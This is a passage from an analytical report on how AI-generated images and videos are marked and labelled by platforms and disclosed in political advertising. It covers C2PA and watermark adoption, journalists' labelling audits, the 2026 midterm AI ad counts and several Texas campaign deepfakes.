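All three can be lost or removed, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. Manifests and watermarks have different weaknesses, so some companies now use both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the manifest as the source of detail and the watermark as a backup for when the metadata does not survive. C2PA's standard also allows a watermark to hold an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, so a platform that receives a picture without its metadata could still retrieve its full history. This works only if somebody has stored the copy and the platform looks it up.

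### How the coalition grew, and who stayed out

C2PA began as a response to disinformation in general, before image generators were widely available. It drew on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, a joint effort by the BBC and Microsoft. C2PA announced its founding on 22 February 2021, Twitter joined that May, and version 1.0 of the standard came out in January 2022. The camera maker Sony joined in March 2022, and in October 2023 Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with the standard built in.

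In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to mark their output as part of voluntary commitments announced by the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fifth of the eight commitments was to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, using provenance data, watermarks or both. The companies also promised tools for checking whether a file came from their systems.

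The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) left the seven companies a good deal of room on watermarking. Their promise covered only audio and visual content, not text, and exempted content that people could readily distinguish from reality. It applied only to models more powerful than those already released, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images, and only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, for which there was no deadline. The companies also did not promise that social media platforms would show the marks to viewers, even though three of them owned large platforms: Google (YouTube), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn). TikTok, X, Pinterest and Snapchat were not parties to the promise.

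Some observers doubted the pledge immediately. The Associated Press noted, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. In DW's *AI: White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content*, the non-profit Common Sense Media welcomed the agreement but said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

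The companies built marking systems. Google announced SynthID five weeks after the pledge and, according to C2PA (2024), joined C2PA's steering committee on 8 February 2024. OpenAI started attaching manifests to DALL-E 3 images that year and joined the committee on 7 May, and Meta joined on 5 September. Tools for checking the marks took longer. OpenAI could detect the invisible marks in its Sora videos by late 2025 but kept the detector for internal use. In May 2026, nearly three years after the pledge, it previewed a public tool for images. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, Meta released a public scanner that summer.

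Twitter was a member of the coalition until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X, and Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard in 2025, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). X's absence matters more than most because the same business runs both a large platform and an image generator, Grok, which does not add C2PA manifests.

X nevertheless seems to make some use of other companies' marks. In March 2026, its head of product announced that metadata from AI tools would help X find creators who post AI war videos without disclosure, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) reported. That month a Japanese web developer uploaded three AI images to X and described the results in Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026). X automatically labelled the image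 from ChatGPT but not the ones from Gemini and Grok, and the internal name of its notification included "C2PA". Three images are too few to estimate a rate, but the test suggests that a platform can leave the coalition and still use its standard in some cases.

Watermarking has become less fragmented since then. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May 2026 and added audio on 31 July. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) also named the South Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs as adopters, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will follow soon. Meta is the main exception and uses its own watermark, Content Seal. According to EBU Spotlight, a Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's scanner missed some of the company's own images after a common edit. Meta replied that the scanner was a preview and that the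 watermark should survive common edits, though heavy ones could destroy it.

By July 2026 C2PA had more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). TikTok moved up to the steering committee that month. Membership is a poor measure of what viewers see, because a company can join and mark its own files without showing anyone else's marks.

### From the generator to the viewer

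An automatic label reaches a viewer only if the generator marks the file and the mark survives the upload, at least until the platform checks for it. The platform's software must then recognise the mark, the platform must display a label, and the viewer must notice it.

Suppose, with invented rates, that generators mark 90% of AI files, that 80% of those marks survive uploading, that platforms recognise 80% of the surviving marks, and that they display a label for 70% of the ones they recognise. Out of 1,000 AI files, 900 have a mark, 720 still have it after the upload, platforms recognise 576, and about 403 get a label:

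0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40

Each stage works for at least 70% of the files that reach it, but 60% of all files end up without a label. If half of viewers notice the labels, disclosure is effective in about 20% of viewings. The share of files with a label would rise from 40% to 58% if platforms displayed every mark they recognised, but only to 45% if every generator marked every file.

Adding a second mark makes it more likely that at least one survives the upload. If a watermark survived 90% of uploads and failed independently of the metadata, both marks would fail in only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases, so at least one would survive 98% of the time. In the example, that raises the final share to 49%, but only if platforms check for both marks. OpenAI decided to use SynthID as well as C2PA for this reason, but the decision can have little effect unless platforms do so.

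Real failures occur at every stage:

- Marking: in 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a manifest nor a visible watermark to its videos, according to The Washington Post.
- Upload: C2PA itself observes that social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt manifests when they make their own copies of a file at a different size or quality.
- Recognition: platforms may look for one kind of mark and miss another, which turned out to be the main problem in the 2026 audit.
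- Display: Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.
- Noticing: a viewer may never open the menu or description that contains the label, as Meta's click figures suggest.

### What happened when journalists uploaded AI files

In the autumn of 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a manifest reading "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight large social platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube showed a notice, which was in the expanded description and read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms removed the manifest, so a viewer who saved the video could not use it to check the origin. YouTube evidently used the manifest before removing it,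 so a video can be labeled on one platform and have no manifest when someone downloads it and reposts it on another.

For Indicator's *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (23 October 2025), Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators, which is hard to blame on poor coordination between companies.

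Mantzarlis repeated the exercise for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (18 March 2026). He made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them to the same five platforms. IPTC (2026) analysed the results by generator, which helps explain the differences.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Results by generator |
|---|---|---|
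| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About half | All from OpenAI, but missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta |

The patterns depend mostly on which marks each company's software checks for. OpenAI and Google put C2PA manifests in their files, while Meta used the IPTC field. LinkedIn appeared to read only manifests, so it found nothing in Meta's files. Pinterest read both kinds of mark but could not process Google's more complex manifests. Instagram appeared to read only the IPTC field, although Meta has sat on C2PA's steering committee since 2024 and had promised to use the standard to label AI images. Indicator also found that the results depended on the device used to upload the file.

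LinkedIn's 67% therefore depends on the mix of generators in Mantzarlis's test. LinkedIn labelled every file from two of the three generators and none from the third, Meta. If Mantzarlis had made two-thirds of his files with Meta's tools, the same software would have labelled about 33% of them, and if he had left Meta out, 100%. Testing thousands more files from the same three companies would not have made the figure a better estimate of how much AI content LinkedIn labels in general.

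Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of files in March than in October, and Google had become more consistent about adding manifests to its files. If each platform received the same number of files in March, the average rate across the five was about 46%, up from 33% in October. Like LinkedIn's score, that comparison is rough, because a different mix of generators could change the average without any platform changing its software.

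### What the audits leave out

Neither audit measured how often platforms label AI content that ordinary users post. The journalists used well-known generators and knew where each file came from. Ordinary users also post material from programs that add no marks, copies that have passed through several apps, and re-edited clips, all of which should lower the rate of automatic labelling. But some users declare their AI use voluntarily, which raises the total share of labelled posts.

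The audits also could not detect false labels, because the journalists posted only AI-generated files. A platform that put an AI label on every upload would have scored 100%. How often a labelling system mislabels real photographs is important, particularly now that YouTube uses a detector. The tests did not measure whether viewers noticed or understood the labels either.

Labeling rates could well be higher now than in March, since YouTube overhauled its labels in May and OpenAI added SynthID the same month. In August, Indicator tested public checking tools and fooled nearly all of them.

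Partial labelling has a cost that a simple success rate hides. If viewers get used to AI labels, they may take an unlabelled picture to be real. Let a be the share of AI-generated pictures in a feed and r the share of those that get labels, and assume that the platform never mislabels a real photograph. The share of unlabelled pictures that are AI-generated is then

a(1 − r) / (1 − ar)

If 30% of the pictures on a platform were synthetic and the platform labelled 40% of those (both figures are invented), about 20% of the unlabelled pictures would be synthetic (0.18 / 0.88), and a viewer who relied on the labels would have no way to tell which. Labelling 90% of the synthetic pictures would reduce that share to about 4%. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in an interview with Indicator that incomplete labelling could affect online trust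 in unexpected ways.

The gaps also weaken the disclosure norm, which depends on people believing that others disclose. A creator who scrolls past obviously synthetic videos without labels will conclude that hardly anyone discloses, because she can't tell when a file was marked and the platform didn't show it.

### Unfinished work or an empty promise

The companies did not dispute Indicator's first audit. Representatives of Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record but told Indicator that AI labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, which did not answer Indicator's questions, told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were only one part of its strategy and that adoption would take time.

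The improvement between October and March supports the first reply. So does the fact that OpenAI and Google use different versions of the standard, because a platform that reads one may misread the other. Google also has a point that it has other ways to inform people. It lets anyone check a file for SynthID in its Gemini app, and by May 2026 people had done so 50 million times. But a person has to suspect a picture before checking it, and even if each check had involved a different watermarked file, people would have checked at most one in every 2,000 of the images and videos Google had marked. More importantly, the journalists counted every visible label, whether a manifest, a watermark, a detector or some other signal had triggered it, so having several signals does not explain why viewers saw no label.

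Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it". The March results largely support him. LinkedIn labelled every file from OpenAI and Google, so reading both versions was possible at the time, and Pinterest could read the IPTC field. Whenever a platform failed on a type of file, at least one competitor could already handle it. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI suggested that companies respond to this criticism by identifying the specific technical obstacles, so that others can help, instead of citing complexity in general.

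David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concluded more harshly from the second audit that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This is too sweeping for the July 2023 promise, which was mainly about marking, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all now mark AI images in some form and have built public checking tools. His criticism is better supported for the promises platforms made later to show labels to their users. Meta broke its promise most clearly, since Instagram failed to label six of seven AI images five months after the first audit publicised the problem.

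Google signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI content in July 2026, but Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to find clear information. That may become a problem, but in the March audit the typical AI post on Instagram had no label.

The audits cannot show how much of the improvement was voluntary. The gains between October and March are equally consistent with companies gradually keeping a promise and with companies preparing for the disclosure laws due to take effect in California and the EU in the summer of 2026.

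## Campaign pledges and what campaigns did

A campaign can disclose its use of AI without a platform's software by putting a line of text on the screen or having the narrator read a sentence. Before recent elections, political consultants, parties and technology companies all made promises about AI, but some promised only to avoid or combat deception, and a campaign can avoid deceiving people without labelling anything. The 2026 midterms were the first US elections with large numbers of AI ads, and researchers who tracked the ads found an AI disclaimer on roughly a quarter of them.

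### Four kinds of promise

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) is a trade body whose board has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In April 2023 the board voted unanimously to condemn generative-AI deepfakes in campaigns, and on 3 May AAPC (2023) issued a policy statement for members. The statement added no new rule to the association's code of ethics. AAPC reasoned that the code already covered deepfakes because it condemned false and misleading statements, and "at its core, 'deep fake' content is a deception". The law firm Holtzman Vogel, in *AI Content Changes the World of Politics*, quotes the association's conclusion that the technology "has no place in legitimate, ethical campaigns". The firm also notes that AAPC defined deepfakes narrowly, as realistic images or audio of people that are intended to mislead or create false conclusions.

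The promise was about deception, so a consultant could replace stock footage with AI footage, or have a model draw an opponent as a vampire, and leave off a label without breaking it. It also bound only the association's members, who number more than 1,700 by AAPC's count, and not the candidates and outside groups that hire them. When a robocall imitated President Biden's voice in early 2024, AAPC denounced it and urged the whole industry to follow the code. By October 2025 the association had launched a guide for members to the deepfake laws of 26 states, which it advertised as a way to avoid lawsuits and protect voters' trust (AAPC, 2025). By then 86% of consultants said they had used AI, and a third used it daily.

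Party agreements in Europe went further. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, European parties signed a code of conduct promising to avoid deceptive AI content and to label AI-generated material. Several German parties made a similar agreement for the 2025 federal election. Bicchieri thinks a common pledge can assure participants about one another's conduct, and an agreement among rivals, unlike a professional code, gives each party that assurance about its opponents. The United States had no equivalent. The consumer group Public Citizen called on both major parties and their presidential candidates to pledge not to use generative AI to mislead voters, but that pledge would not have required labels.

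Technology companies made a third kind of promise in February 2024, when several of them signed "A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections", according to the legal guide *7 Tips for Leveraging Artificial Intelligence While Managing Risks in Political Campaigns*. They signed it at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders. As its title indicates, the accord covered only deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. The companies promised to develop ways to detect deceptive election content and trace its origin, and to respond when it appeared on their services, but they did not promise to label every political ad that contained AI material.

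The last kind is a label on a single ad, which discloses the use of AI in that ad but doesn't commit the campaign to labeling its next one. In 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad made from AI images about an imagined second Biden term and disclosed this in small print on the screen. Three years later an ad by the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton about his opponent carried the notice "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence."

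| Promise | Who made it | Disclosure | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPC policy, 2023 | Consultants' association, for its members | Not promised | Deepfakes condemned |
| European and German party codes | Parties that signed | Promised | Promised to avoid deceptive AI content |
| Munich tech accord, 2024 | Technology companies | Work on tracing AI content, but no general label for ads | Promised to combat it |
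| Label on a single ad | One campaign | Given for that ad | Nothing promised |

### Why 2024 was a poor test

American campaigns had few chances to break these promises in 2024, because they hardly used AI in ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in that election cycle (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Election misinformation that year mostly took older forms, such as staged pictures and misrepresented real ones (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*).

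Tuquero also cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, which explains that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. That is a social restraint of the kind Bicchieri describes, but it restrained the use of AI. A campaign that avoids AI has nothing to disclose, so the quiet of 2024 is very weak evidence of whether campaigns accepted a duty to label.

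The Munich accord is hard to assess. Critics called it weak because it set no penalties and did not commit the companies to removing deceptive content. The companies could reply that the year passed without AI disrupting the US election, but if campaigns were holding back for reasons of their own, the companies had little to combat. Indicator's 2025 tests, in which five large platforms labelled only a third of AI posts, are better evidence of what the signatories could do. Google, Meta and TikTok had all signed the accord. The tests did not use political ads and took place after the year the accord covered, so they show that the companies' labelling systems were unreliable but not that anyone broke the accord.

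### Why federal regulators set no general rule

Two US agencies considered rules on AI in political advertising. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, invited comments in August 2023 on a petition from Public Citizen. The petition asked the commission to clarify that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deepfakes, but did not ask for labels. The advocacy groups Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy supported the petition's request (Schneidman, *Protect Democracy joins CLC*).

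On 19 September 2024, the commissioners voted to close the petition without starting a rulemaking. Sean Cooksey, then chairman, gave several reasons, each of which he thought sufficient: the commission lacked clear authority from Congress, it lacked technical expertise, a general rule might raise constitutional problems, and it was better to judge cases one at a time while federal campaigns were making relatively little use of AI. The last reason has weakened most, because spending on AI ads, as measured by the Wesleyan group, has risen more than 3,000-fold since 2024. The argument about authority does not depend on the number of AI ads, and only Congress can settle it.

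The FEC issued an interpretive rule instead of a new regulation (The Conference Board, *FEC Interpretive Rule on AI in Political Ads*, 2024). The rule confirmed that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology the offender uses. This narrow ban forbids a candidate to pose as speaking on behalf of an opponent, which an ad doesn't obviously do if it names its real sponsor and shows the opponent in an invented scene. Even where the ban applies, it punishes fraud but doesn't require anyone to label an ad.

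A bill by Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, would have given the commission a clear basis for a disclosure rule. According to Holtzman Vogel, it would have required a statement on any regulated political ad containing AI-generated content. Congress has not enacted such a requirement, and the Wesleyan researchers noted in September 2026 that there was still no federal mandate.

In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone services, ruled that existing legal restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices cover AI-generated voices. It also proposed requiring broadcasters to tell audiences when a political ad contains AI-generated content, but never adopted the proposal. Republican commissioners opposed it, arguing that the agency should not regulate campaign speech and that voters would be confused if an ad carried a disclaimer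 on television but not online, where the rule would not apply. One of those opponents, Brendan Carr, has chaired the agency since 2025. The objection about online ads has some force, because much AI political material circulates on social media, but the rule would at least have covered television ads, which can also reach large audiences.

### The Wesleyan counts

Campaigns therefore entered the midterms with a mix of state laws, platform ad rules and whatever restraint the pledges had encouraged. The best record of what they did comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which published running totals during the year. The table combines the group's figures with those journalists reported from its October and post-election counts.

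| Count | Ads identified | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | Under $50,000 | – | – | – |
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% | 18% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% | 11% |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% | 12% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | – | 90% | – |

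The May count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), and the September count from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October total is from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and Greenwood adds the disclosure and party shares. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the October total covers ads up to 11 October. The post-election figures are from Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

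These sums are large for a new technique but small compared with the cost of the election. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) reported that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated in late October that total campaign ad spending was more than $10 billion. Even the post-election figure for AI ads is less than 2% of that. The Wesleyan researchers regard all their totals as undercounts.

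Because each count includes the earlier ones, the disclosure percentages understate how much the newly added ads differed from the first group. In May, 48% of 33 ads is 16 ads with a disclaimer. In September, 31% of 164 is about 51. The researchers had therefore added 131 ads, of which about 35 had a disclaimer:

(51 − 16) / (164 − 33) = 35 / 131 ≈ 27%

The October list had 56 more ads. Of the 220 ads, 27% (59 or 60) disclosed AI use, so only eight or nine of the 56 new ones did. The share with a disclaimer fell from nearly half of the first group to about a quarter of the second and about 15% of the third.

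Ads without disclaimers also had larger budgets on average. The 69% of ads that lacked a disclaimer in September accounted for 78% of the spending. On a total of $80 million, that averages about $550,000 for each undisclosed ad and $350,000 for each disclosed one. Voters were therefore probably even less likely to see a disclaimer than the count of ads suggests, although spending is only a rough guide to how many people saw an ad.

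### How much of the fall is real

Part of this decline may have come from the way the researchers found the ads. In May they mainly searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports, and watched for obvious deepfakes. The first method finds only ads that disclose, and the other two find some that don't, but mostly conspicuous ones. Staff coders had also just begun examining ads for signs of AI, but had not caught up with ads aired through 24 May. By September, the list included ads that coders had flagged and the team had confirmed.

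A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let d be the true share of AI ads that have a disclaimer, p the chance that researchers find an ad with one, and q the chance that they find an ad without one. The share of disclosed ads on the researchers' list is then

dp / (dp + (1 − d)q)

Suppose a quarter of all AI ads had a disclaimer throughout the year and researchers found 90% of those. If in May they found only 30% of the ads without a disclaimer, 50% of the ads on their list would have one. If staff coding later raised that 30% to 80%, the share would fall to 27%. These rates are invented, but they nearly reproduce the published decline even though no campaign in the example changed its behaviour.

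The same formula suggests that the October figure is too high, because the list exaggerates disclosure whenever q is lower than p. The value of q is surely still lower, since a disclaimer reveals the use of AI, while a well-made AI scene without one can go unnoticed. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, acknowledged in May that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses.

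Some of the decline could still be real. The September and October counts came less than six weeks apart, after staff had been coding ads for months, and the ads added between the two counts had the lowest rate of disclosure. But coders may have been working through a backlog, so some ads added in October may have first aired earlier. Advertisers in a general election also differ from those in primaries. A better test would have the same coders examine a random sample of all political ads from each month.

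Disclosure never passed half in these counts, even on a list that favoured it, so they rule out the possibility that campaigns once routinely disclosed AI use and then stopped. Advertisers in the first wave of AI ads may have been more cautious about the new tool than those in the later, larger wave.

Thirty states required some form of disclaimer for AI content in political ads by October, and AI ads had run in 34 states, according to Greenwood. Some of the 27% must have had disclaimers because the law required them, so the share that disclosed voluntarily is smaller. Leaving out a disclaimer was not always illegal, however. In California, for instance, a candidate named Pratt published AI videos without labels, but state law requires a disclosure only if the sponsor meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

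The percentages also combine very different uses of AI. Rogelberg notes that these range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to recreating a candidate's likeness. The overall rate of 27% doesn't show whether campaigns labeled candidates' likenesses more often than generic AI-generated footage.

### Why most of the ads were Republican

Republican sponsors led every count by a wide margin, and by October they accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Deck's post-election figure of 90% may be a share of spending, which would fit the October figure much better than a share of ads. Republican sponsors had about 178 of the 220 ads in October, so reaching 90% of ads would have taken about 200 more in just over three weeks, all of them Republican.

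Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about ethics and about how their own party's voters will react. He thinks Republican voters have been more willing to accept AI ads because leaders such as President Trump support the industry. In Bicchieri's terms, these voters are part of a Republican campaign's reference network, so a consultant who expects no complaints from them has little to fear from using AI, even if the rest of the public disapproves.

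Cost is another explanation. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than conventional commercials. Democrats could benefit in the same way, so this can explain the gap between the parties only if the parties also differ in attitude or habit. Greenwood reports that more Republican than Democratic consultants use AI every day.

None of this shows that Republicans disclose less often, because the party shares only describe who made AI ads. A party could make most of the ads and still label them at the same rate as its opponents, or a higher one. Journalists have examined unlabelled ads from both parties.

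Many AI ads were caricatures. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes several from Republican primaries. In Georgia, Brad Raffensperger's ads showed his opponents firing guns into the air and fighting with padded sticks, and Burt Jones released an entirely AI-generated ad in which his rival shovelled money into a furnace. In Kentucky, supporters of Representative Thomas Massie showed his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole. Hardly any viewer would mistake these for news footage, which may be why some sponsors saw no need for a label. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told Tuquero that before AI, such scenes would have required a film studio, and few candidates would have bothered.

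### Three ads from Texas

Texas's AI campaign ads were the most closely examined of the year, but the state had no law requiring campaigns to label them. A disclosure bill passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads by candidates in the March primary. Google and Meta do require political advertisers to disclose realistic AI content.

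Paxton's ad about James Talarico, his Democratic opponent in the general election for the Senate, shows a lifelike Talarico at a desk, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis. He declares that God was nonbinary and created six genders. Dale Leal writes that Talarico starts out writing in pen and ends up drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal reports that the ad puts remarks Talarico really made in an unbelievable setting, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Both descriptions can be right, since the ad could use Talarico's own phrases in a speech he never gave.

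The AI notice appears at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds in. Anyone who stops watching before then sees no disclosure, but the ad still counts as having a disclaimer under the Wesleyan method. Talarico, whose objection was not about the notice's placement, said that the makers of such ads "are lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation because they mislead people.

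In January 2026, Senator John Cornyn, who later lost the Republican nomination to Paxton, posted an AI video depicting Representative Wesley Hunt, another Republican rival, as a "show dog". The Texas Tribune found no disclosure on the video, which it considered more sophisticated than the other ads it reviewed. Its reporters checked the video with the detection service Hive Moderation and Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the probability that it was AI-made at 99%, though the newspaper cautioned that detection tools make mistakes. The reporters also noticed blurred signs in the background, an oddly folded US flag and slightly unnatural movements. Cornyn's campaign did not explain the video to the newspaper.

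Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico in the Democratic primary, released an ad in February called "Texans don't back down. We rise." It presents her as a champion of Texans' voting rights and ends with a picture of her among a large crowd of supporters. According to Gemini, Google's AI made that picture. The faces of Crockett and the people closest to her are clear, while some of the others are blurred and their bodies lack definition. After social media critics complained that she had used AI to portray supporters, her campaign replied that the ad was the product of "hundreds of hours of real craft" and union labour, but did not say whether it had used AI.

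These ads show how easily a campaign can meet a pledge to disclose AI without meeting a pledge not to deceive, or the reverse. Paxton disclosed his use of AI, but his ad put a lifelike version of his opponent in a scene that never happened, which is close to what the consultants' association condemned. His defenders could call it satire too absurd to mislead anyone. Cornyn disclosed nothing, but his ad showed Hunt as a dog, which was unlikely to mislead even viewers who didn't notice the AI. Crockett's picture is the least outrageous of the three but arguably most needs a label, because it is realistic, suggests support that the picture can't prove she had, and contains nothing to alert a casual viewer.

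The Crockett campaign's answer is also evidence about norms. A campaign that saw nothing wrong with an AI crowd could have admitted to it. By talking about craft and labour instead, her staff behaved as if they thought an admission would hurt the campaign. That suggests they felt some expectation of authenticity, but not that they felt obliged to disclose.

Other Texas candidates labelled ads that state law did not require them to label. An earlier Paxton ad, in which Cornyn dances with Crockett among faceless figures, ends with an AI disclaimer. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the state House, published a parody with fake versions of Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and her opponent, Angelia Orr, whose narrator says at the end that it is a parody using AI tools. Wall's spokesperson called clear disclosure one of the campaign's safeguards. A cartoonish video of Crockett and Trump as babies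 had YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice, although YouTube's rule exempts plainly unrealistic scenes. In this small group of ads, the obvious fakes were labelled more often than the convincing ones. Sponsors risk little by labelling a joke, and may gain some protection from complaints.

Outside groups are harder to hold to any pledge, because voters can't easily punish them. Over several days in June 2026, the conservative non-profit Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking Talarico. The ads received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, Tuquero reports, and the group did not answer questions about them. In one, he wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Another shows him sweeping in front of a border fence and unrolling a welcome mat for a group of armed men. Talarico had said that the border should have a welcome mat and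 a lock on the door, but the ad left out the lock. Viewers would have learned from an AI label that the fence and the men were fake, but not that half of the quotation was missing. A group could have cut that half just as easily with ordinary editing software.

### What the ads did to voters

Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot.

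Election results are weak evidence about the effect of ads, however. Attacks can narrow a candidate's win without changing the outcome, and a party can lose for reasons unrelated to its advertising. AI ads were also such a small part of total spending that even a fairly strong effect would be hard to see in the overall result. To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the accusation, researchers would need to randomly assign voters to see either an AI ad or an ordinary attack ad with the same message, then compare their opinions.

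Disclaimers may not protect voters much either. A researcher quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said research has found that they do not effectively stop false ads from persuading people. Ridout likewise thinks that voters who recognise an ad as AI can still absorb its misinformation. Their claim is plausible, since an ad can leave an impression of a candidate even if nobody believes the scene took place. It weakens the case for labels as a defence against false claims, though voters could still want to know that a scene is synthetic. In an October survey, 95% of likely voters rejected fake videos of opponents saying things they never said.

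Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people scroll too quickly to notice that a parody isn't real, and that the makers of fake ads are often happy if viewers take them literally. Ridout worries that voters may instead decide they can't believe anything and stop trying to base their votes on facts. Both could happen at once with different voters, and neither would show up clearly in an election result.

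Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have much left to try. The strategists seem to have concluded that campaigns need more practice. If campaigns had instead concluded that the ads failed because voters resented them, they would have had a reason to hold back, as they did in 2024.

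## Undisclosed synthetic media from leaders, governments and prestigious institutions

Rules on paid political ads do not cover much of what presidents, governments and parties publish, because they post most of it for free on their own accounts. Donald Trump mainly uses Truth Social, which his own media company runs. Some of the AI material leaders post is too cartoonish to fool anyone, while some looks like a news photograph. Critics often treat both kinds as one problem, which lets a leader defend a fake photograph by pointing to the cartoons.

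### Three questions for each case

1. Does the sender have high status? A high-status adopter is a person or institution whose conduct many others watch, such as a head of government, a national party committee or a famous magazine.
2. Did the sender say that AI made or altered the content? A tiny notice in a corner counts as a weak yes. A label that a newspaper adds later does not count.
3. Could an ordinary viewer, scrolling past without looking anything up, have taken the content for real?

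Here, "sender" means whoever published the content, because outsiders often can't find out who made it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it was unclear in many cases whether Trump or his staff had created an image or only reposted someone else's.

Synthetic media falls into three categories, depending on how easily viewers could mistake it for a record of real events. Obvious fantasy shows things that nobody could mistake for such a record. A realistic fabrication looks like a real photograph or recording of a plausible event. Ambiguous content falls between the two, for example when a sender mixes fake pictures with genuine ones or posts a crude fake about an event viewers had some reason to expect. The most serious cases are realistic fabrications that a high-status sender published without disclosing that they were fabricated.

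### American cases, 2023–2025

On 5 June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, posted a video on Twitter attacking Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, for his closeness to Anthony Fauci, a scientist who helped to lead the US response to Covid-19. One shot showed six pictures of the two men together under the banner "Real Life Trump". Media forensics experts judged that three of them were probably AI-generated, according to Business Insider. NDTV's *Is Trump Kissing Top US Scientist Dr Anthony Fauci?* (2023) describes one in which Trump kisses Fauci on the nose. The kiss might have made a viewer suspicious, but the fabricated images of the men hugging would not, especially beside three real photographs and under that banner. The video did not disclose that any of the images were fabricated.

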